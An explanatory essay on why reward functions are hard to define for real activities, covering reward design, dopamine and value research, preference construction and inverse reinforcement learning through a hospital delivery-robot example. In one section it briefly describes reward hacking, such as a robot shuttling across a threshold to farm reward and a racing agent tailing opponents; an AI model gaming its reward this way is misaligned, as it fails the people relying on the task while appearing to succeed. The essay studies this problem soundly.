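# Why rewards are hard to define for real-world activities

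## What a reward function is and how it differs from a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play board games, robots that walk, and the large language models behind chatbots. Somebody has to supply the reward function each time, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, leaves that to the user.

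People seldom think of their goals as reward functions. A nurse wants a patient to be comfortable and a cook wants the dinner to be good, but neither could say what number a given second of the work deserves. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) uses two characters to describe how a goal is translated into a reward. Alice, a designer, thinks of a task, such as balancing a pole or reaching a winning position in chess. She turns it into a reward signal for Bob, a learning agent, who learns from that signal throughout his life. The task objective is what Alice wants done, even if she has never written it down. Bob maximises the reward, and if Alice translated her objective badly, he has no other source of information to correct it.

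### States, actions and returns

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicine from its pharmacy to a ward. An engineer divides the floor plan into squares. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for the next decision, which here means the square the robot is on and whether the service corridor is open that day. An *action* is one of the robot's choices, which are to move to a neighbouring square or stay where it is. After each action the robot is in a new state, and the *reward function* assigns a number to the step. The engineer writes a simple reward function in which moving onto the ward earns +10 and ends the trip, and every other action earns −1 because time matters.

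This is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step and not on how the robot got there. Murphy notes that most of the literature assumes Markov rewards.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of states and actions, here from the pharmacy to the ward. The robot has two sensible routes. The first takes four moves and crosses the waiting room on the second and third. Its rewards are −1, −1, −1 and +10, which sum to 7. The second takes six moves and goes around through the service corridor. Its rewards are −1 for each of the first five moves and +10 for the last, which sum to 5.

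Usually the agent does not maximise the plain sum. It maximises the *return*, in which a *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the route through the waiting room has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58, and the corridor route has a return of 1.81. A robot that stays in the pharmacy forever gets −1 at every step, for a return of −10. So the robot learns to go through the waiting room. Where chance affects what happens next, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over possible trajectories, weighted by their probability.

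According to Murphy, discounting keeps the return finite when the activity might never end, and it encourages the agent to finish sooner. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, for example, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting also amounts to assuming that the activity has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at the next step. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. Every action in the pharmacy, including staying put, has a reward of −1, so the robot would then have no reason to set off. The engineer must therefore choose γ as well as the rewards, and the ward staff probably have no opinion about γ to guide that choice.

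### What the engineer's numbers left out

Patients on crutches have to move out of the way of a robot delivering medicine through the waiting room. The nurses would gladly wait two steps longer for the medicine to spare the patients this, but nobody thought to mention it. The patients and nurses are stakeholders, people whose goals the system should serve, as distinct from the engineer who builds it. Keeping the robot out of the patients' way was part of the task objective from the start, but the reward function had no term for it.

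The engineer can add a penalty for each step in the waiting room. A penalty of 2 lowers the return of the short route from 4.58 to 1.16, which is less than the corridor's 1.81, so the robot takes the corridor. A penalty of 9 has the same effect on most days. But when the corridor is shut, crossing the waiting room has a return of −10.81, while staying in the pharmacy forever has a return of −10, so the robot stays there and never delivers the medicine. Any penalty above about 8.5 has this effect. An engineer who typed 9 probably meant "avoid this if you can", but the number also sets a trade-off between disturbing patients and failing to deliver medicine, which nobody at the hospital had agreed to.

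### Why games were easy

Researchers avoided most of this trouble in games, because a game comes with its own score. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes the reward used to train a program that mastered the board game Go, which was zero at every step before the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The developers still had to choose a rule set, because Go's rule sets differ in rare cases on who has won, and they needed one that gives a computable score for any game.

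Even when an activity has a score, developers often add other rewards. Mathewson describes how OpenAI trained agents for the team video game Dota on a weighted sum of many game signals chosen by experts on the game. When the team rewarded only winning and losing, training was about ten times slower. Sony's developers, working on the racing game Gran Turismo, rewarded their agent for progress around the track. They found that it would learn to follow a fast enough opponent, collecting the progress reward without risking a collision, so they added a reward for passing. In both projects, the developers could check the handmade reward against who actually won the match or race.

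Kitchens, clinics and conversations have no such scoreboard. Mathewson argues that researchers could write rewards by hand because they had also written the environments, but "we do not program the world". The habit of working on games and standard test tasks has also hidden the problem from many researchers. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most studies report results on benchmarks whose rewards somebody else has already defined. In a real application, the reward becomes a major factor in whether the project succeeds.

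### The reward design problem

Both the racing game and the hospital involve two separate standards. The agent maximises the reward, and the designer judges what comes out by some other measure, such as races won or medicine delivered without fuss. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this separation into a search problem. In the more compact notation of *MLREF* (2026), a paper on automating the search, it reads:

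R* = argmax F(π_R; E), over all R in the candidate set

Here R is one of the candidate reward functions that the designer is willing to consider. E is the environment: the states, the actions, and the way actions change states. π_R is the policy that a learning algorithm arrives at when it trains on R in that environment. F is the fitness function, which takes a policy and returns a single number for how well it does the job. "Argmax" means the candidate for which that number is largest, and R* is that candidate. F scores behaviour, not the reward function itself, so the straightforward way to evaluate R is to train an agent on it and see what the agent does. In the 2009 version, F scores the agent's whole history, and the designer wants the highest average score over a range of environments.

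The hospital fits this scheme. F gives 1 point for a delivery and subtracts points for each step the robot takes through the waiting room. The hospital has to specify how many points to subtract, and the candidates are 0, 2 and 9. Suppose the robot makes one trip a day and the corridor is shut one day in ten.

| Penalty in R | Corridor open | Corridor shut | F if a crossing costs 0.5 | F if a crossing costs 1.5 |
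|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | waiting room | waiting room | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | corridor | waiting room | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 9 | corridor | no delivery | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If a crossing subtracts half a point, the reward function with a penalty of 2 is best. If it subtracts a point and a half, the one with a penalty of 9 is best, and it is right to leave the medicine in the pharmacy one day in ten.

If the designer used F itself as the reward, the agent would often learn too slowly. *STRIDE* (2025), which applies the scheme to humanoid robots, starts from a true measure of success that may be hard to optimise, for instance because it is zero almost everywhere. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly matched to what the designer intends, and rewards that match well but give the agent too little to learn from.

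Singh and colleagues showed in simulation how much the best reward function can differ from F. They placed an agent in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. F counted the time steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not add to F directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many produced more fitness than the best reward function based on hunger alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. The size of the difference between these values mattered a good deal, because rewards that made not being thirsty too attractive kept the agent from eating often enough.

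In a second experiment the food was in boxes, and in one version no food appeared until halfway through the agent's life. The best reward function in that version rewarded the agent for opening boxes, which did not increase its fitness for the first 10,000 steps but prepared it for when the food appeared. Both results depend on the agent being a limited learner, because an agent that could work out the perfect policy in advance would gain little from extra rewards related to water or boxes.

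The experiments were possible because the researchers had written F themselves, in a world small enough that F could simply count meals. The formula doesn't produce F, so anyone using it must already have one. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) draws F from metrics supplied by a human operator or determines it automatically. In *STRIDE*, F exists as code, like every other part of the problem, and the designer can query it for a policy's score. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but in the hospital someone still has to decide how bad disturbing a patient is compared with giving a dose late. The formula makes this somewhat easier because F, though it must still return a number, only has to score behaviour after the fact, and people can often judge a result they could not have specified beforehand.

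### The reward hypothesis and three terms for failure

Much of the field rests on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. As quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, it holds that any goal or purpose can reasonably be equated with "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number. For the hospital, this would mean that some rule for assigning numbers exists under which earning the highest expected total is the same as doing what the hospital wants. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* sets out to specify the conditions under which this is true. Even if such a rule exists, the hospital may have no way of finding it.

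Engineers build reward functions out of features, which are measurable quantities such as speed, contact force or the square a robot occupies. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of something that matters but that nobody can measure. Steps inside the waiting room are a proxy for disturbing patients, but a poor one at night when the room is empty. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the written reward function and the task objective, such as the missing term for patients in the engineer's first attempt. *Reward hacking* is scoring highly on the written reward while failing the task objective. For example, if the engineer forgets to end the trip on arrival, the robot can go back and forth across the threshold of the ward and collect 10 each time it enters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that simulated humanoids can similarly score well on a walking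 task by hopping along while facing backwards.

Three claims offer explanations of why the step from goal to reward function is so hard:

1. Human rewards are internal, and nobody can observe them directly. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, place the sources of all of an animal's reward signals inside the animal. If the same holds for people, an engineer cannot read a person's reward off and copy it into a machine.
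2. Most human activities resist formal definition, so that no program could compute a score for them even if everyone involved agreed on what a good outcome was.
3. The need for mathematics limits who can set goals for machines. Historically, according to Mathewson, the people who wrote the rewards were game designers and researchers in reinforcement learning and control theory, and the people who live with the resulting behaviour may be another group entirely.

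## Why a person's own reward cannot be observed directly

AI safety researchers often claim that human rewards are internal. Steinhardt and Evans, writing about programs that infer people's goals from their behaviour, state that human reward functions are "never directly observed". Whether they are right depends on what a person's reward is. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise AI researchers for using "reward" to mean sometimes how desirable a situation is in itself, sometimes a biological signal that promotes learning, and sometimes a goal.

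A person's "internal reward" can mean a feeling, a brain signal or a set of numbers inferred from their choices, and an engineer who wanted to copy it into a machine would face different problems with each. For example, a nurse who watches the delivery robot push through the waiting room may feel annoyed. Something may also happen in her brain that makes her less likely to send the robot that way again. An economist who watched her schedule deliveries for a month could assign a number to each crossing and each late dose so that the schedules she chose had the highest totals.

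### The signal in the brain

Scientists have recorded what looks a lot like a reward signal from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Rats will press a bar to electrically stimulate the pathways around these neurons, and often prefer this to food.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on instead, and the juice no longer set off a burst. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the firing fell below its resting rate just when the juice would have come.

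This pattern matches a quantity from reinforcement learning, the temporal-difference error:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV̂(t+1) − V̂(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, γ is the discount factor, and V̂(t) is the animal's prediction at time t of the return still to come. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1. An untrained monkey predicts nothing, so the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. A trained monkey fully expects the juice, so the error when it arrives is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The trained monkey's error occurs at the light instead, where it is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the juice doesn't come, the error at the time it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

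The juice was worth 1 throughout, so anyone who took the firing as a measure of how much the monkey values juice would wrongly conclude that trained monkeys don't care for it. To work back from the prediction error to the reward, an observer would also need the monkey's predictions, which are just as internal. The formula also takes the reward, r(t), as an input, and Schultz and colleagues list "access to a measure of reward value" among the things a brain needs before it can compute the error. Their theory explains how an animal learns from rewards, but not what makes juice rewarding.

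The signal also does not show which reward the animal received. The neurons responded the same way to a piece of apple as to juice. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal learning from this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

Researchers have since repeated the basic finding in many species and tasks. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls it one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but also describes many dopamine neurons that don't fit it. Even in the original recordings, only 55 to 80% of the neurons fit the finding.

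Other work suggests that dopamine also responds to events that involve no reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) presented 14 rats with pairs of neutral cues, with no food involved. A always came before B, and C before D. Dopamine release was similar for all four cues at first. With repetition it fell for all of them, but faster and further for B and D, which the rats could now predict. When the researchers reversed the order for five other rats with the same training, so that B and D came first, the response to those two cues returned at once. A burst of dopamine therefore doesn't have to mean that anything good has happened. *The phantastic organ*, a 2026 article on theories of the brain, argues instead that dopamine reflects confidence in a plan, which in many experiments would look the same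 as a reward error.

If dopamine signals the error, some other part of the brain might signal the reward itself. The main candidates are the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a 2023 review, activity there tracks how much people value sums of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. One study found that activity in part of this region tracked the rate at which people traded money for looking at attractive faces. We would expect these results if the brain valued everything on a single scale.

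Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the scale exists. In an early study, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Some later studies found steadier responses, but Hayden and Niv report that most show this dependence on the alternatives. This suggests that the neurons reflect a comparison already made. Most experiments also use only a few options, so neurons that merely distinguish the options can appear to rank them.

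Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a common scale, they should respond the same way to two 0.1 ml offers of juice together as to a single 0.2 ml offer. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this. Experiments that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex have not settled the question either. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, a 2023 study, notes that electrical stimulation there can bias an animal's choices, but that experiments that damaged or silenced the region gave conflicting results.

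Even with better electrodes, scientists would struggle to identify neurons that encode value, because they infer how much an animal values something from what it chooses. They then look for neurons whose activity matches that inferred value, but neurons that track anything else that influences choice, such as attention, will match too. To tell value neurons from preference neurons, scientists would need a case where value and preference differ, and a way to measure value without relying on preference. Hayden and Niv argue that no such measure exists.

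### Wanting and liking

Even a brain signal that reliably drove a person's choices might not track what the person enjoys. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls that, until experiments on rats changed his mind in the late 1980s, he and his colleagues believed that wanting a thing and liking it necessarily went together. Most of the field also believed then that dopamine produced pleasure.

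The experiments used facial expressions to judge liking, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without any sign that they liked it more. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, rated milkshakes normally even when they were apathetic about getting them.

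Robinson and Berridge also describe an experiment with cocaine users who could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button delivered saline and the other a dose of cocaine too low to produce any feeling or detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, treats these cases as exceptions. According to the review, wanting normally follows the value of the reward and departs from it mostly when drugs, disease or experimenters interfere with dopamine. The evidence above fits this view, and wanting and liking probably do go together for a nurse on an ordinary shift. But an engineer who copied a signal from the nurse's brain would still have to know whether it reflected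 wanting or liking, because a machine built to satisfy wanting would keep supplying things that its owner had stopped enjoying.

A person's considered judgement can conflict with their brain's built-in reward function. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on AI safety, considers people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. In the essay's terms, the built-in function would score the drug highly, but the person's learned values outweigh that score. Some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which the essay likens to editing their own reward function. A machine that perfectly copied the built-in function would seek out the drug that the person had chosen to avoid.

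### Asking people how it felt

Feelings are private, so the obvious way to find out what an experience was worth to someone is to ask them. One difficulty is that the answer depends on when they are asked.

Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996) that people's memories of pain can differ from what they reported at the time. They had 154 patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, and another 133 do the same during a treatment that breaks up kidney stones. Afterwards the patients judged the total pain of the procedure. Their judgements closely followed the pain they had reported at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. Some procedures took many times longer than others, but patients did not remember the long ones as especially bad.

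Psychologists call the moment-by-moment record *experienced utility* and the later judgement *remembered utility*. Suppose one patient rates the pain of a procedure at 3, 5, 8 and 7 before it ends. A second patient gives the same four ratings, followed by 4, 2 and 1. The second patient has more pain in total, 30 against 23. But if patients remember the average of the worst moment and the last one, the second remembers less pain, 4.5 against 7.5.

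Redelmeier, Kahneman and Joel Katz tested this in a randomised trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, published in 2003. For half of the patients, the doctors briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients remembered the whole examination as less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale, and were somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in later years.

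A return is a sum of rewards over time, like the total of the minute-by-minute ratings, but the patients' memories were nothing like a sum. An agent trained on the ratings would finish the examination as soon as it could, while one trained on the memories would learn to add a few minutes of mild discomfort. It is hard to call either agent wrong, because the extra minutes are unpleasant, but a patient who comes back for screening may have a cancer caught early. More accurate measurement would not show which agent is right, because the patients answered honestly both times.

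Even the rating in the moment is a report, and nobody can check it against the feeling itself. One patient may rate a feeling 6 that another would rate 4. Mathewson adds that people sometimes disagree with themselves from one day to the next. Expectations also affect ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's work on how people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. A nurse who has put up with late medicine for ten years may well rate a late delivery as fine.

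### Reading reactions from the body

If people's reports are unreliable, an engineer might try to measure their reactions directly. When people see a mistake, their own or a machine's, electrodes on the scalp can detect a characteristic change in voltage within about half a second. Several research groups have used this change, called an error-related potential, as a reward signal.

In *Learning from EEG Error-Related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interaction* (2010), Ricardo Chavarriaga and José del R. Millán tested whether a program could use a person's brain activity to classify a cursor's moves as right or wrong. Volunteers watched the cursor, which was supposed to move towards a target. The program recognised 75.8% of the wrong moves and 63.2% of the right ones.

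Those figures make the reward noisy. If one move in five is wrong, then in 100 moves the program will flag about 15 of the 20 mistakes, but also about 29 of the 80 good moves, so only about a third of the moves it flags will be mistakes. Averaging over repeated moves helps a lot, and in this simple task the agent could work out the right behaviour after a few trials. In a hospital, the same situation may not come up often enough for averaging to work.

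A person's face is easier to record than their reward. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Yuchen Cui, Qiping Zhang and colleagues filmed people watching an agent drive a taxi around a simple game. The viewers' pay depended on how well the agent did, so they had a reason to care. A neural network learned to use their facial expressions and head movements to estimate how good or bad recent events in the game had been. Its estimates were better than chance, and the method partly carried over to a robot sorting rubbish.

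The researchers could check the network's estimates because they had decided in advance what each event was worth and paid the viewers accordingly. The payments in effect gave the viewers a reward function, and the researchers then recovered part of it from the viewers' faces. The nurse's rewards are not known in advance, so it would be much harder to tell whether the network had estimated them correctly.

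These methods detect a person's reaction to an event but not the standard behind it. A camera in the waiting room might record the nurse wincing as the robot goes by. She may be sorry for the man on crutches, she may have noticed that the robot is late, or it may have startled her. Each explanation calls for a different change to the reward function, though the last may require only a quieter motor. Her wince also does not show how she would judge the corridor route, which she has not seen the robot take.

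Some reactions may not reflect a person's values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. It is debatable whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values, and any program that learns from the video has to assume an answer. A reward can also come long after the event that caused it. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a person who realises, an hour after a confusing remark, that it was a compliment. The person feels pleasure at that moment, but a camera would record nothing happening then that could explain it.

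### Preferences that form when someone asks

The nurse may not have a reward function at all, although the discussion so far has assumed that one exists and that the engineer can't access it.

The best-known evidence comes from a 1971 experiment in which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered 173 students pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4, and the other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16. The students first chose between the bets and later priced each one separately. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot.

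If the students had looked up a stored value for each bet, the long shot would have to be worth both less and more than the safe one. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollars on offer, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when asked for them. Hayden and Niv adopt this view and add that when people are consistent, it may be because constructing a preference tends to produce the same result each time.

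People can choose without assigning a value to each option. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents, pick the cheapest, and consider size only if the rents are close. Hayden and Niv cite laboratory studies in which people preferred to look at one attribute at a time across all the options instead of adding up a score for each option. Such rules can even lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no assignment of numbers to the three options can reproduce those preferences.

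Some reinforcement learning algorithms also work without values, adjusting the policy directly and never storing what each action is worth. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the agent's tendencies to take each action may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The behaviour is perfect, but nobody could tell from those four numbers that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

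People seem to learn, at least some of the time, which option to choose without learning what it is worth. In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv describe, volunteers learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. The experimenters then asked them to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. The volunteers tended to pick the losing option, apparently because it had been the right choice in its own pair.

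Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the argument beyond the laboratory. In decision theory, a preference is only a ranking of two options and doesn't include the reasons for it. People's reasons draw on concepts such as honesty, health or beauty. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options under each relevant concept, weighs these evaluations against one another according to the context, and then decides. The nurse might judge the waiting-room route to be good for the patient upstairs but inconsiderate to the people on crutches, and work out how much each matters when she has to choose. On a different day, or with a different patient upstairs, she could weigh them differently without having changed her values. Sometimes she may be unable to compare them at all.

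If people form preferences when asked about them, the person or program asking influences those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system designed only to satisfy expressed preferences can't distinguish between respecting people's wishes and shaping what they come to want.

The evidence against stored values is strong for close calls and unfamiliar choices, which the gambling experiments tested, but weaker elsewhere. Nobody has to construct a preference for less pain during a colonoscopy, for example. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but deny that it does so by default. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people have values, but doubt that those values take the form of a function that returns a number for any situation.

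### A reward function as a model

Economists' standard reply is that a theory of choice doesn't need to describe the mind. In 1953 Milton Friedman gave the example of an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew advanced geometry. The geometry predicts his shots even if he doesn't know it. Similarly, a reward function can predict what the nurse will choose, or help a robot serve her, even if nothing in her head corresponds to it.

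The reply is correct within limits, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a version of it. In narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another, and a single number can represent the result well enough. They expect such a model to work in the setting it was built for, but doubt that it would work in others.

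The St Petersburg game shows why a person's own reward cannot be observed directly. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each extra toss. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the average prize, and there is no limit to the number of possible endings, so the average is infinite. Yet people won't pay even $10 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this by supposing that each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the one before. But according to Hayden and Niv, the worth of an extra dollar would have to fall so fast to explain this reluctance that the same assumption fails to predict people's choices in other contexts.

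A modeller can always make the theory fit a person's choices by letting the value of an option depend on more things, such as what the person has just eaten, seen or chosen. Hayden and Niv object that this soon becomes circular, because a value that can change with every recent event is compatible with any behaviour and so predicts none. A simple reward function for the hospital's deliveries might be quite good on an ordinary weekday but could be badly wrong on the night of a major accident, and the modeller could not tell this from the month of weekday choices used to fit it.

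### How strong the claim is

If a person's reward is a feeling, nobody else can observe it directly. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because people's reports and facial expressions give others information about their feelings, and doctors manage pain with little else. It is harder to decide what the reward should be based on. The colonoscopy patients' feelings during the examination and their memories of it lead to different rewards, and an engineer with perfect access to both still would not know which to use.

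If reward is a brain signal, the claim that it cannot be observed directly is too strong, because scientists have recorded dopamine neurons for decades. But these recordings largely measure how much a reward differed from what the animal expected, and no one has shown that the brain holds a single scale of value from which the rest of a person's reward could be read. Better experiments could reduce this obstacle, but even a complete recording would not settle whether a machine should serve what a person wants, what she likes or what she thinks best.

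If reward is the number a theorist uses to explain choices, then "internal" is the wrong word for it. The economist's number for a robot crossing the waiting room is part of a model of the nurse, so nobody can observe it in her, just as nobody can observe geometry in the billiards player. The economist has to fit it to what she does, and more than one reward function may fit equally well. The nurse may also never have weighed disturbing a patient against giving a dose late until the engineer asked her to. If so, her answer will depend partly on how he worded the question.

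## Why behaviour does not reveal a unique reward

An engineer who cannot observe the nurse's reward can still watch what she does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers, from a person's behaviour, a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Economists were already working on nearly the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces a version of it to 1964.

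A robot with the nurse's reward function could plan routes through a new hospital wing, even though it would have none of her routes there to copy. Inferring rewards from behaviour works on a large scale for some tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), describes how researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

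People may not have reward functions at all, but suppose that they do. Their behaviour still fits many different ones.

### From actions to a set of rewards

A simplified version of the hospital has three places in a row: the pharmacy, a landing and the ward. A porter always walks from the pharmacy to the landing and on to the ward, then stays there. The engineer knows the layout, sees every move, and assumes that the porter maximises his return with a discount factor of 0.9. The unknown reward function gives the porter p for each step he spends in the pharmacy, l for each step on the landing and w for each step on the ward.

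The engineer first calculates the return of the porter's policy from each place. Staying on the ward forever gives a return of w + 0.9w + 0.81w + … = 10w. The return is l + 9w from the landing and p + 0.9l + 8.1w from the pharmacy.

If the policy is the best one, moving on must be worth at least as much as staying put for one step first. On the landing this means 10w ≥ l + 9w, or w ≥ l. In the pharmacy it means l + 9w ≥ p + 0.9l + 8.1w, or p ≤ 0.1l + 0.9w. The option of turning back adds no conditions.

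Ng and Russell proved that the same procedure works for any finite number of states. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state. P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a is the same table for someone who always takes action a. I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the policy's return from each state, and the formula compares the expected return from the next state when following the policy with that when taking action a.

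The procedure produces a set of reward functions that can be very different from each other. If p, l and w are 0, 0 and 1, the porter values being on the ward. If they are −1, 0 and 0, he only wants to leave the pharmacy. If they are 0, −5 and 1, he hates the landing but crosses it anyway. All three satisfy both conditions. A robot built to maximise the second reward function could stop on the landing with the medicine without losing any reward.

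The set also contains rewards of 0, 0 and 0, and of 5, 5 and 5. If every state has the same reward, every policy has the same return, so anything the porter does is optimal. This problem has been known since Ng and Russell's work. More observation does not solve it, because a constant reward also fits anything the porter might do in another building. Amin and Singh distinguish this problem from differences of scale, which do not affect behaviour. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

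Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes constant rewards, whose margin is zero, but the porter's behaviour gives no reason to think that his actual reward has a wide margin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that when the engineer observes several imperfect people, software may also return a constant reward, depending on how it breaks ties. One of its remedies is to compare the demonstrators with a policy that the engineer knows, or assumes, to be much worse.

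### Rewards that differ by a potential

Even reward functions that look like opposites can have the same best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that engineers add to help an agent learn faster. They showed that an engineer can assign any number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to each state, and add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, without changing which policy is best.

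The delivery robot's reward function gives +10 for moving onto the ward, which ends the trip, and −1 for every other action. We can assign the landing a potential of 20 and the other two places a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | F | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy to landing | −1 | 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 | 17 |
| Landing to ward | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| Stay in the pharmacy | −1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 |
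| Stay on the landing | −1 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 | −3 |
| Landing to pharmacy | −1 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −21 |

From the pharmacy, walking straight to the ward has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 under the original rewards and 17 + 0.9 × (−10) = 8 under the new ones. Staying in the pharmacy forever has a return of −10 under both. From the landing, going to the ward has a return of 10 under the original rewards and −10 under the new ones, while staying forever has returns of −10 and −30. Every option from the landing has a return 20 lower under the new rewards, so the order of the options is unchanged.

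This always happens because the added terms cancel. The first step of a trajectory adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, which leaves −Φ(s₀), and this depends only on the starting state.

This helps engineers who write rewards, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer them from behaviour. The original function describes a porter who wants to deliver medicine. The new one seems to describe a porter who loves reaching the landing and dislikes arriving on the ward, yet both porters behave the same way.

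Cao and colleagues calculated how much of the reward function remains unknown when a person chooses with some randomness and an observer knows the exact probability of every action. Suppose a hospital has 100 places with five possible actions in each. The reward function then has 500 unknown numbers. The five probabilities in each place must sum to 1, so the observer learns only four independent numbers per place, or 400 in all. The other 100 reward numbers can take any value. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) reports a similar limit for robots that learn from demonstrations. The data show which action the expert prefers in a given state, but not how good it is to be in that state.

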